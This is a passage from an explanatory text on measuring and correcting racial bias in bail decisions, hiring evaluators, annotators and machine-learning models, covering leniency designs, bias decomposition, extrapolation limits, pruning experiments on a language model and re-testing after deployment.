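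The result depends heavily on the share of Black defendants who would misbehave. If half would, the judge released 96% of those who would behave well and 40% of those who would not. Weighted by the overall misconduct rate, the gap falls from 10 points to 4.4.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied this method to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They call the gap between people with the same misconduct potential disparate impact, and think that a court would probably require evidence of such a gap but might not find it sufficient. Among defendants who came before the same court at the same time, judges released white defendants 6.8 points more often than Black defendants. The researchers extrapolated the misconduct rates in three ways:

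| Curve fitted across judges | Misconduct rate, white | Misconduct rate, Black | Disparate impact (points) | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 | 62% |

A local linear fit gives the most weight to the judges closest to a release rate of 100%. The researchers used it for their main result because it is the most flexible of the three and gives the lowest estimate. By that estimate, nearly two thirds of the gap in release rates was disparate impact, and 87% of judges had a gap that disadvantaged Black defendants.

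This estimate includes indirect effects of race as well as direct ones. A judge who never considers race but relies on criminal records will also show disparate impact if biased policing has given Black defendants longer records. Controlling for criminal history and the type of charge shrinks the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points, which the researchers treat as a case of included-variable bias. In a model they fitted of how judges decide, the disparate impact comes partly from a stricter standard for Black defendants and partly from judges' use of race as a sign of risk.

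### Correcting a model of misconduct

The same method can measure bias in an algorithm. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) trained a machine-learning model on New York bail data without race as an input. The model still recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

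The three economists then worked out how to remove such a gap in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), which a journal published in 2025. They define an algorithm's bias as the coefficient Δ in the regression

score = a + Δ × Black + c × true outcome + error

This corresponds to equal treatment of the equally qualified, one of the four targets that a developer can choose. If the score is a weighted sum of inputs, the bias can be split exactly between them:

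Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Here β is an input's weight in the model, and Γ is the average difference in that input between Black and white people with the same true outcome. An input adds to the bias only if both β and Γ are nonzero.

In the hiring example, suppose that the certificate alone determines true performance. Black and white applicants with the same performance then have the same certificate status, so Γ for the certificate is zero. For neighbourhood it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bias of the blinded model is

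0 × 10.5 + 0.6 × (−2.3) = −1.4

This is the 1.4-point shortfall found earlier, and all of it comes from neighbourhood.

The researchers' preferred correction removes these differences from the inputs before training:

adjusted input = input − Γ × Black

Every Black applicant's neighbourhood value drops by 0.6, so both groups average 0.2. A model fitted to the evaluators' ratings then gives the adjusted neighbourhood no weight and becomes the certificate-only model, 47.6 + 10.8 × certificate. Any other model that is a weighted sum of the adjusted inputs would also be free of bias in this sense.

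Developers can instead leave the inputs unchanged and constrain training to choose the most accurate weights for which the terms Γβ add up to zero. In the hiring example, this again gives neighbourhood no weight. With more inputs, bias against Black applicants through one input could remain if another input offset it.

Another option is to correct only the finished scores by subtracting Δ from every Black person's score, which here means adding 1.4 points. This works for models of any form, but it leaves the neighbourhood penalty in place. Adjusting inputs or scores this way also requires using each person's race at the time of scoring, which is the use of race that carries the greatest legal risk.

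Arnold and colleagues used 567,687 New York cases. The judge's decision led to release in 72% of them. They trained a conventional model on the released defendants, with 12 inputs such as age, previous convictions, missed court dates and the type of charge, and used it to score all defendants. To calculate Γ for all defendants, they needed to know how misconduct potential relates to race and to each input. They estimated these relationships by extrapolating across judges, as they did for the overall misconduct rate. For instance, they calculated for every judge the share of released defendants who both had a previous felony conviction and misbehaved, and extended the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

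The conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Nearly all the inputs contributed to this gap. When set to detain as many people as New York's judges did, the model recommended release about 5% less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave the same way.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Squared error compared with the conventional model |
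|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 | – |
| Corrected for selection only | 2.7 | about 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for selection, with adjusted inputs | 0 | 12.1% lower |

The final model is both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one, a result Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch". The gain in accuracy comes entirely from correcting for selection. Removing the racial gap reduced that gain by an amount equal to about 0.4% of the conventional model's error. An employer whose model already corrects for selection should therefore expect to lose some accuracy by removing the gap.

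The estimated 12.5% gain is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the extrapolation being right. Nobody observed the detained defendants' behaviour, so the researchers calculated each model's error from the extrapolated quantities. They had fitted the selection-corrected model by choosing the weights that minimised this same error, so by this measure it could not have done worse than the conventional model.

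Ignoring selection made little difference to the racial gap. When the researchers calculated the corrections from released defendants only, the three methods left gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points, which they report as statistically insignificant. This is encouraging for developers who don't have random assignment. It may not apply to employers, though, because they turn away most applicants, while New York's courts released most defendants.

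One objection to the definition is that a score can be accurate for everyone and still fail this test. Suppose that, among both white and Black defendants, 50% of those with a previous conviction would misbehave and 20% of those without one would. Suppose also that 30% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants have a conviction. A model that scores everyone at their true risk gives each defendant either 50 or 20. Among the defendants who would misbehave, 52% of the white ones and 71% of the Black ones have a conviction, so their average scores are 35.5 and 41.4. Among those who would not misbehave, the averages are 26.3 for white defendants and 31.5 for Black defendants. The test therefore measures a bias of 5 to 6 points against Black defendants, even though any two people with the same score are equally likely to misbehave.

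Correcting that gap would give a Black defendant with a conviction a lower score than a white defendant with the same record and the same risk. The correction is easier to defend if biased policing produced the extra convictions, because a conviction would then be weaker evidence of a Black defendant's risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that competing definitions of fairness generally cannot all be met at once, and they chose theirs because it fits the judges' legal task. Their correction does not suit a developer who wants defendants with the same risk to receive the same score.

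### Testing the assumptions

**Random assignment.** In New York, supervising judges set the shift schedule for each courthouse. Judges can ask for particular shifts, so the researchers compared only judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same kind of shift in the same month. They checked whether lenient judges had received different kinds of defendants. In the 2024 study, the probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance was 12% for all defendants, 45% for white defendants and 9% for Black defendants. These figures do not show a failure of random assignment, but the 9% figure is not very reassuring.

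Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, warn that some common versions of this check go wrong when there are many decision-makers. A researcher who regresses defendants' characteristics on estimated leniency may find differences that do not exist. They recommend an estimator that excludes each case when calculating the leniency of the person who handled it. They also advise starting from how the institution assigns cases. Many units of the US patent office, for example, assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. An employer whose recruiters choose which applications to read has no comparable source of random assignment.

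Adjusting for time and place also assumes that they shift every judge's rates in a similar way. When Arnold and colleagues (2022) let each judge's rates follow a separate trend, the estimates of disparate impact stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

The estimate assumes that the judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining the defendant. This is plausible because bail judges make a single decision and do not try the case. But they can also set cash bail, and people who stand to lose money may be more careful to turn up in court. When Arnold and colleagues counted only release without cash bail as release, disparate impact explained 55% of the racial gap, close to the original 62%. Two studies they cite also found no separate effect of the amount of bail.

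Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, point out a related assumption, that the imagined policy affects outcomes only by changing who is released. If releasing everyone weakened deterrence, more people might offend, and the misconduct rate would exceed any extrapolation from today's judges. In hiring, the assumption would fail if recruiters also trained the people they hired, because a lenient recruiter might be a better or worse trainer.

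**The form of the extrapolation.** Several of New York's judges release close to 90% of defendants, so the curves need to be extended only a short way beyond the data. Arnold and colleagues tested this extrapolation on a quantity they already knew. They predicted misconduct for every defendant from recorded characteristics, hid the predictions for those detained, and tried to recover the average prediction for all defendants. The 95% interval from the local linear fit contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. The check is useful but covers only recorded characteristics, and what judges notice at the hearing could follow a different pattern.

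The algorithm's gap in the conventional model was between 2.4 and 2.7 points, whatever the curve. In the model corrected for selection, it ranged from 2.1 points with a straight line to 4.2 with a quadratic.

One can also avoid the curves and use the range of possible misconduct rates. When all the judges in the 2022 study are pooled, this range is 20.4% to 43.7% for white defendants and 23.1% to 53.6% for Black defendants. If the white rate is 34.6%, as in the main estimate, disparate impact disappears only if the Black rate is 51.6%. That 17-point difference in risk would be nearly twice the study's largest estimate. Using the records of judges who release 90% of defendants narrows the range for disparate impact to between 4 and 7 points.

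Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed the New York data without assuming a curve. Their range for the disparate impact was only moderately wider than the spread of estimates from the different curves, and it still excluded zero after they allowed for sampling error. The finding of disparate impact therefore does not depend on the choice of curve, but the estimate of its size does, which matters to a developer who needs a number to subtract from scores.

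Researchers who compare judges often assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for detention. Evidence from courts where several judges rule on the same case contradicts this. Kolesár and colleagues prove that the assumption would not narrow the range for a question like this one, where detained defendants cannot commit the misconduct, so researchers can drop it.

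**Rearrest as a measure of misconduct.** If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, rearrest data overstate Black defendants' misconduct. Overestimating their risk generally makes a judge look less biased, as the example of the single judge showed. Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest that their figure may be a lower bound. They found a similar level of disparate impact when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

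The consequences are worse for an algorithm, because the correction equalises scores among people with the same recorded outcome. If the record is biased, the corrected scores are too. Random assignment of judges doesn't remove this bias, because all the released defendants face the same police. When the researchers trained the conventional model on one kind of misconduct at a time, the racial gap was 2.4 points for rearrests and 1.1 points for missed court dates, though these gaps are not directly comparable unless both kinds of misconduct are equally common. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most research on bias in such tools treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

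### Hiring and judgments without a true outcome

Job performance is a real outcome, but employers usually hire too few people for this method. Suppose the most lenient recruiter hires 10% of applicants, and 80% of those do well. The share of all applicants who would do well could then be anywhere from 8% to 98%. A line fitted to recruiters who hire 5% to 10% of applicants would have to be extended to 100%, and a slight curve in the true relationship would make the estimate useless.

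An employer can avoid extrapolation by running an experiment. In the ideal version, described in the 2024 study, researchers observe the outcome for a random sample of people, regardless of what anyone decided about them. For example, an employer could give a paid work trial to randomly chosen applicants, including some whom the evaluators would reject. The employer could then directly calculate how race, the inputs and performance in the trial are related.

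Without an experiment, small changes to a hiring system are easier to evaluate than large ones. As D'Amour explains, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that when an algorithm is compared with human decision-makers, the range of possible answers is proportional to the share of people the humans rejected but the algorithm would accept. If a corrected model would hire 2% of applicants the evaluators turned down, only the performance of that 2% is unknown.

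Random assignment would not help with many judgment models, because there is no outcome to reveal. If a lenient moderator leaves a post online, no later event establishes whether it was toxic. Readers may complain, but a complaint is another human judgment and may carry the same bias against a dialect. Comparing strict and lenient annotators shows how much they disagree, but not which of them is right. Most preferences between chatbot answers also lack an outcome to compare them with, except where someone can check the content, as with a sum or a point of law.

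*Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes between a system that predicts facts and one that predicts how people judge those facts. Whether a defendant will miss a court date is a question of fact, but whether a post is offensive enough to remove depends partly on what the rules should forbid, so a developer cannot look up the answer in later records. Γ cannot be calculated for such judgments because there are no people "with the same true outcome" to compare. An experiment that changes only the racial cues can still estimate the direct effect of race, but it cannot show whether equally acceptable posts by Black and white authors get equal scores.

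## Applying a bias estimate to new people and settings

An estimate of bias describes how particular evaluators rated particular applicants. An employer who wants to use it for a new office, a different pool of applicants or a newer model needs a further assumption, for example that evaluators deduct the same number of points from every Black applicant.

### When one group is missing from part of the data

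In a variant of the hiring example, no Black applicant with a certificate has ever applied. The evaluators gave 50 points to white applicants without a certificate, 60 to white applicants with one, and 46 to Black applicants without one. The developer has to predict how the evaluators would rate a Black applicant with a certificate.

| Assumed penalty | Predicted rating | Correction needed | Value of the certificate after averaging out race |
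|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points for every Black applicant | 56 | 4 | 10 |
| 8% of the rating | 55.2 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 4 points, but only without a certificate | 60 | 0 | 12 |

All three assumptions fit the existing ratings perfectly. In a regression, they differ only in the coefficient k:

rating = 50 + 10 × certificate − 4 × Black + k × certificate × Black

k is zero if the penalty is constant, −0.8 if it is proportional, and 4 if it vanishes. The product of certificate and Black is zero for everyone in the data, so k can't be estimated by collecting more ratings of the same kinds of applicants. A developer who leaves the term out assumes that k is zero, and the software will report 56 without warning.

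How much this matters depends on the correction. Scoring everyone as white uses only white applicants' ratings, so certificate holders get 60 whatever k is. Averaging out race also uses the missing rating, so the certificate's value changes with k, as the last column shows for equal weights. Adding a fixed 4 points to Black applicants' future ratings is riskier still, because if the penalty disappears with the certificate, Black certificate holders end up 4 points ahead of white ones. Scoring everyone as white fails in the opposite case, where only Black applicants have a qualification, such as a degree from a particular historically Black college.

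King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove a general version of the problem. Take two models that make the same prediction at the centre of the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes of each. Then, for a new case,

difference between their predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance of the case from the centre of the data

Two models that fit the data equally well can disagree more about cases further from the data. Confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the model were right. Looking for a better model doesn't help either, because there are no data on those cases to test the models against.

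### Checking whether the data support a prediction

The simplest check is to count the applicants of each race for every combination of inputs. In the original hiring example, the smallest count is 4 in 100, so every combination includes some applicants of each race. With many inputs, a developer can train a classifier to predict race and look for people whose predicted probability of being Black is close to 0 or 1. These people have few counterparts of the other race with similar inputs. If the inputs include detailed text that reveals nearly everyone's race, hardly anyone has a counterpart.

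King and Zeng offer two tests that require no model of the ratings. One is whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every observation. On a graph with certificate and race as its axes, the applicants in the modified example occupy three corners of a square. The fourth corner lies outside the triangle formed by the other three, so any prediction there is an extrapolation.

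The other test measures the distance between two people as

average over all inputs of (difference on the input / range of the input)

and counts how many observations lie near the new case. As a rule of thumb, "near" means closer than roughly the average distance between two observations. This catches cases that lie inside the hull but in an empty part of it.

King and Zeng applied both tests to data that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy. They imagined turning every autocracy into a full democracy and every full democracy into an autocracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 resulting cases, each a country in a given year, fell inside the hull, so most conclusions about such changes would depend heavily on the choice of model. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a response to criticism of the tests, argues that they are preferable whenever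 researchers are unsure of the true form of the relationship, as they usually are.

*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that data rarely pass the hull test when there are more than a few inputs. With an embedding of a thousand numbers, nearly every new application would count as an extrapolation, so the test is more useful for a short list of named factors.

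A developer should also fit several plausible models and compare their predictions for the people who will be scored. Large differences are a clear warning, but similar predictions are weaker evidence because the developer may have left out a model whose predictions would have differed.

**Reporting bounds.** If ratings run from 0 to 100 and the developer assumes nothing else, the correction for Black certificate holders could be anything from −40 to 60 points. If the developer also assumes that a certificate never lowers a rating and that the evaluators never favour Black applicants over equally qualified white ones, the missing rating lies between 46 and 60, and the correction between 0 and 14.

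It also helps to separate what the data support from what they don't, as *Causal Analysis of Air Pollution Mixtures* (2024) does for the health effects of pollution. In its simulated data, more complex models estimated the supported part more accurately but the extrapolated part less accurately. If 40% of the Black applicants in a new pool hold the certificate, their average penalty is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (penalty for certificate holders)

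The ratings support an estimate of 2.4 points for the first term. If the penalty for certificate holders is between 0 and 14 points, the total is between 2.4 and 8.0 points.

The model can abstain from scoring people outside the data and pass them to a human. If that human is one of the original evaluators, this brings the bias back, so the reviewer should not see racial cues. In this example, only Black certificate holders would be affected, and the employer would have to make sure they did not wait longer for a decision.

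**Collecting new judgments.** More of the same data cannot make up for missing data on the new people or settings. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (2023) proves this for a method that combines data on similar people to estimate what would have happened to someone without an intervention. Without overlap, every algorithm has some cases where its error never shrinks, even with unlimited data.

An employer could fill the gap by asking its evaluators to rate applications with certificates under randomly assigned names. If ratings of similar applications have a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 ratings for each race would usually be enough to distinguish a 4-point penalty from none. Distinguishing a 4-point penalty from a 4.8-point one would take about 600 ratings for each race, and an employer may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the effort.

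### Extrapolating to an unbiased evaluator

A developer may also want to predict how an unbiased evaluator would rate applicants when every known evaluator seems biased. One could estimate each evaluator's deduction, see how ratings change as it shrinks, and extrapolate to a deduction of zero. Economists similarly extrapolate misconduct rates across bail judges to a release rate of 100%, but it is much less obvious what counts as zero bias than what counts as releasing everyone.

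Suppose we estimate by regression that evaluators A, B and C deduct 2, 4 and 6 points from Black applicants. If the data omit a legitimate factor that lowers Black applicants' ratings by 2 points on average, A is unbiased. If the omitted factor raises their ratings by 2 points, A actually deducts 4 points. In both cases, B deducts 2 points more than A.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove the equivalent result for preferences between chatbot answers. They give each annotator a bias θ towards answers with some marker, such as a name associated with one race:

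perceived score = quality + θ × (1 if the answer has the marker, otherwise 0)

Adding 1 to the quality of every marked answer and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias θ changes none of the predicted choices. If the annotators have enough comparisons in common, we can therefore estimate the differences between their biases from their choices, but not their average bias.

To test the method, Ferrara and colleagues signed answers with names and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with Black people. Ordinary training on these preferences raised the probability that a small model would sign with such a name from 52% to 99%. Training with the bias terms lowered it to about 60%, and to about 55% in a larger model. The estimated biases had a correlation of 0.98 with those built into the simulated annotators.

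The problem of the zero point remains despite this success. By default, the method keeps the starting model's rate, which the researchers had made roughly equal for the two groups. If the starting model had favoured one race, the trained model would too. Researchers could instead choose a target rate or use some judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Ferrara and colleagues describe the choice of zero point as a normative decision that the annotators' choices cannot settle.

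If we assume that two answers or applications are equally good when they differ only in the name, any systematic preference between them is bias. An employer can therefore find each evaluator's zero point with a name-swapping experiment. The same assumption is harder to justify for addresses, which might legitimately matter.

**An unbiased evaluator may already exist.** Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, estimate that 42% of Florida Highway Patrol officers discriminated when they gave discounts on speeding tickets. If that estimate is right, a model could be built from the other officers' decisions without extrapolating to a hypothetical unbiased officer. The estimate still depends on an assumption about which drivers are comparable.

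Picking out the unbiased evaluators is hard because a biased evaluator can look unbiased by chance. Suppose 20 evaluators each deduct exactly 4 points, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.3 points on average. The developer should therefore test the evaluators who seem least biased again on new applications.

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) addresses the shortage of data by combining each annotator's labels with information about their demographic group. This works only if the chosen groups differ in the bias being estimated. For tweets in African American English, annotators' attitudes mattered more than their race.

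Some models of individual annotators correct for overall severity rather than racial bias. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) gives each annotator one severity term that applies to every comment. If an evaluator rates equal numbers of Black and white applicants but deducts 4 points only from the Black applicants, such a model estimates that the evaluator is 2 points too harsh. Adding 2 points to all that evaluator's ratings leaves the 4-point racial difference in place. Removing that difference requires a separate term for how each evaluator responds to race.

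*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts individual annotators' ratings of offensive text from their demographics and survey answers, and improves on a baseline by 22%. A developer could use such a model to predict how annotators with unusual attitudes would rate text, but if nobody in the data held those attitudes, the prediction would again be an extrapolation.

Extrapolating beyond the least biased evaluator requires evaluators who saw similar applicants, preferably through random assignment, and an experiment or defensible premise that establishes what counts as zero bias. Whatever else changes along with bias must also keep changing in the same way. Suppose A, B and C deduct 2, 4 and 6 points for race and give 9, 8 and 7 points for the certificate. A straight line predicts that an unbiased evaluator would give 10 for the certificate, but if training persuaded A to ignore race, A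 might well still give 9. A developer who only wants to remove the deduction can set it to zero and leave the other weights alone, without making this prediction.

### What past behaviour reveals about an agent

A related question is whether an AI system that behaved fairly in one environment will do so in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on what an observer can infer. They assume an AI agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The observers also know those effects and can see the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

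Even then, the agent's choices elsewhere may be impossible to predict. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers want to predict which it will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a certain level. Two causal models fit everything the observers have seen. The new treatment has an expected utility of 0.8 and the old one 0.2 under the first model, but 0.4 and 0.8 under the second. The observers cannot tell which model the AI uses, so they cannot predict its choice.

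Bellot and colleagues define the direct discrimination gap as the change in the utility that the agent expects from a decision when a protected attribute changes and the rest of the context stays fixed. For a given decision and context, let u be the average utility observed for people of one race, and p the share of all people who are of that race and in that context. The gap between white and Black people then lies between

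lowest = u(white) × p(white) − u(Black) × p(Black) + p(Black) − 1

highest = u(white) × p(white) − u(Black) × p(Black) + 1 − p(white)

In the original hiring example, white certificate holders make up 30% of applicants and Black certificate holders make up 20%. If the utility of hiring someone is their rating divided by 100, u is 0.60 for the white group and 0.56 for the Black group. The observed difference is 0.04, but the bounds are −0.73 and 0.77. The width of the range between them is always 2 minus the share of people in that context, so the range always includes zero.

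The result for counterfactual fairness is no more informative. The counterfactual gap is the change in expected utility if people of one race, in a given context, had belonged to another. Unlike the direct gap, it lets other factors change as a result. For Black certificate holders in the example, it could be anything from −0.56 to 0.44. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour alone can never show that an agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision close to fair.

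These theorems concern the agent's beliefs about utility, so a developer can still audit a model's outputs, for example by swapping names. The theorems are also a poor fit for a simple judgment model, which predicts a rating and need not choose actions. They matter more for an AI agent that runs a whole recruitment process. Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in several environments, or knowing more about the causal structure, can narrow the range of choices it might make in a new one. Observers who know that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

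### Evidence that corrections fail to transfer

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested how well a correction carries over between tasks. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for products such as a car or a piano, and changed only the seller's name. The model's suggested offers were on average 0.59 standard deviations lower for sellers with names associated with Black people.

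The researchers then disabled parts of the model, a technique called pruning. They scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its weights, then set the activations to zero for neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names. In a second version, they pruned attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on earlier words.

| Prompts used to choose what to prune | Gap after pruning neurons | Gap after pruning attention heads |
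|---|---|---|
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Requests about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Neuron pruning almost eliminated the gap for the prompt it was designed for, but removed only about 37% of the gap when the researchers chose the neurons using other kinds of request. At least 98% of the model's answers remained in a plausible range throughout. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias in the model is partly general and partly specific to context.

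The comparison may exaggerate how specific the bias is. To find neurons that mattered across contexts, the researchers selected only those that appeared in all nine other requests, so they pruned fewer neurons than in the tailored version. This could explain some of the weaker effect. A fairer test would prune the same number of neurons each time. The result for the same product is also a best case, since the researchers chose and tested the neurons on the same prompt.

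Other methods have transferred to new settings with mixed results. Editing the race subspace that Nguyen and Tan found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the prompt's format changed. Karvonen and Marks's edit, however, worked on realistic hiring prompts.

Ma and colleagues argue that the law should place some responsibility on the companies that deploy a model, because its developer cannot anticipate every use. Their results give deployers a good reason to test for bias. But a deployer that can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot prune it, so the developer may still have to make the correction.

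A correction can also move the problem to a different feature. Ferrara and colleagues tested an existing method for discouraging long chatbot answers. At its published strength, it made answers much shorter but raised the share with special formatting to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary training. They also tested two planted biases, one towards names associated with women and the other towards names associated with Black people. Correcting only one left the other in the model, along with part of the corrected one. The formatting result is only an analogy for race, but it suggests that an audit should include cues the correction did not target, such as dialect after a correction for names.

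### Testing again after deployment

There is little direct evidence on how long a correction for racial bias lasts as models and applicants change, but the hiring example shows how one can go out of date. Adding 1.4 points to every Black applicant's score offsets the blinded model's neighbourhood penalty, on average, when 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in neighbourhood 1. If people move and the shares become 60% and 40%, the same model creates an average gap of only 0.5 points between equally qualified Black and white applicants, so the old correction puts Black applicants 0.9 points ahead.

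The score of 48 + 10 × certificate would not need to change, because it doesn't depend on where people live. It could go out of date if the certificate began to measure something different, or if a new course made the certificate much easier to get. If evaluators stopped deducting points from Black applicants, a developer who kept adding 4 points to those applicants' new ratings would create a 4-point bias in their favor.

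An employer should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the prompt, the evaluators, the job or the places where it advertises. Providers sometimes update commercial models, so the employer also needs to record which version it tested. Reusing the same paired applications makes versions easy to compare. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 70 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an audit gap of 1 point.

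Testing on the same examples every round cannot detect a change in the applicants, and a developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes may correct only those examples. Each round should therefore include recent applications that nobody used to design the correction. The developer should repeat the overlap checks on these applications and compare their average scores by race, because a name-swapping test alone would miss a new penalty on neighbourhood. If the correction relies on the evaluators' past deductions, the developer also needs a sample of their new ratings.
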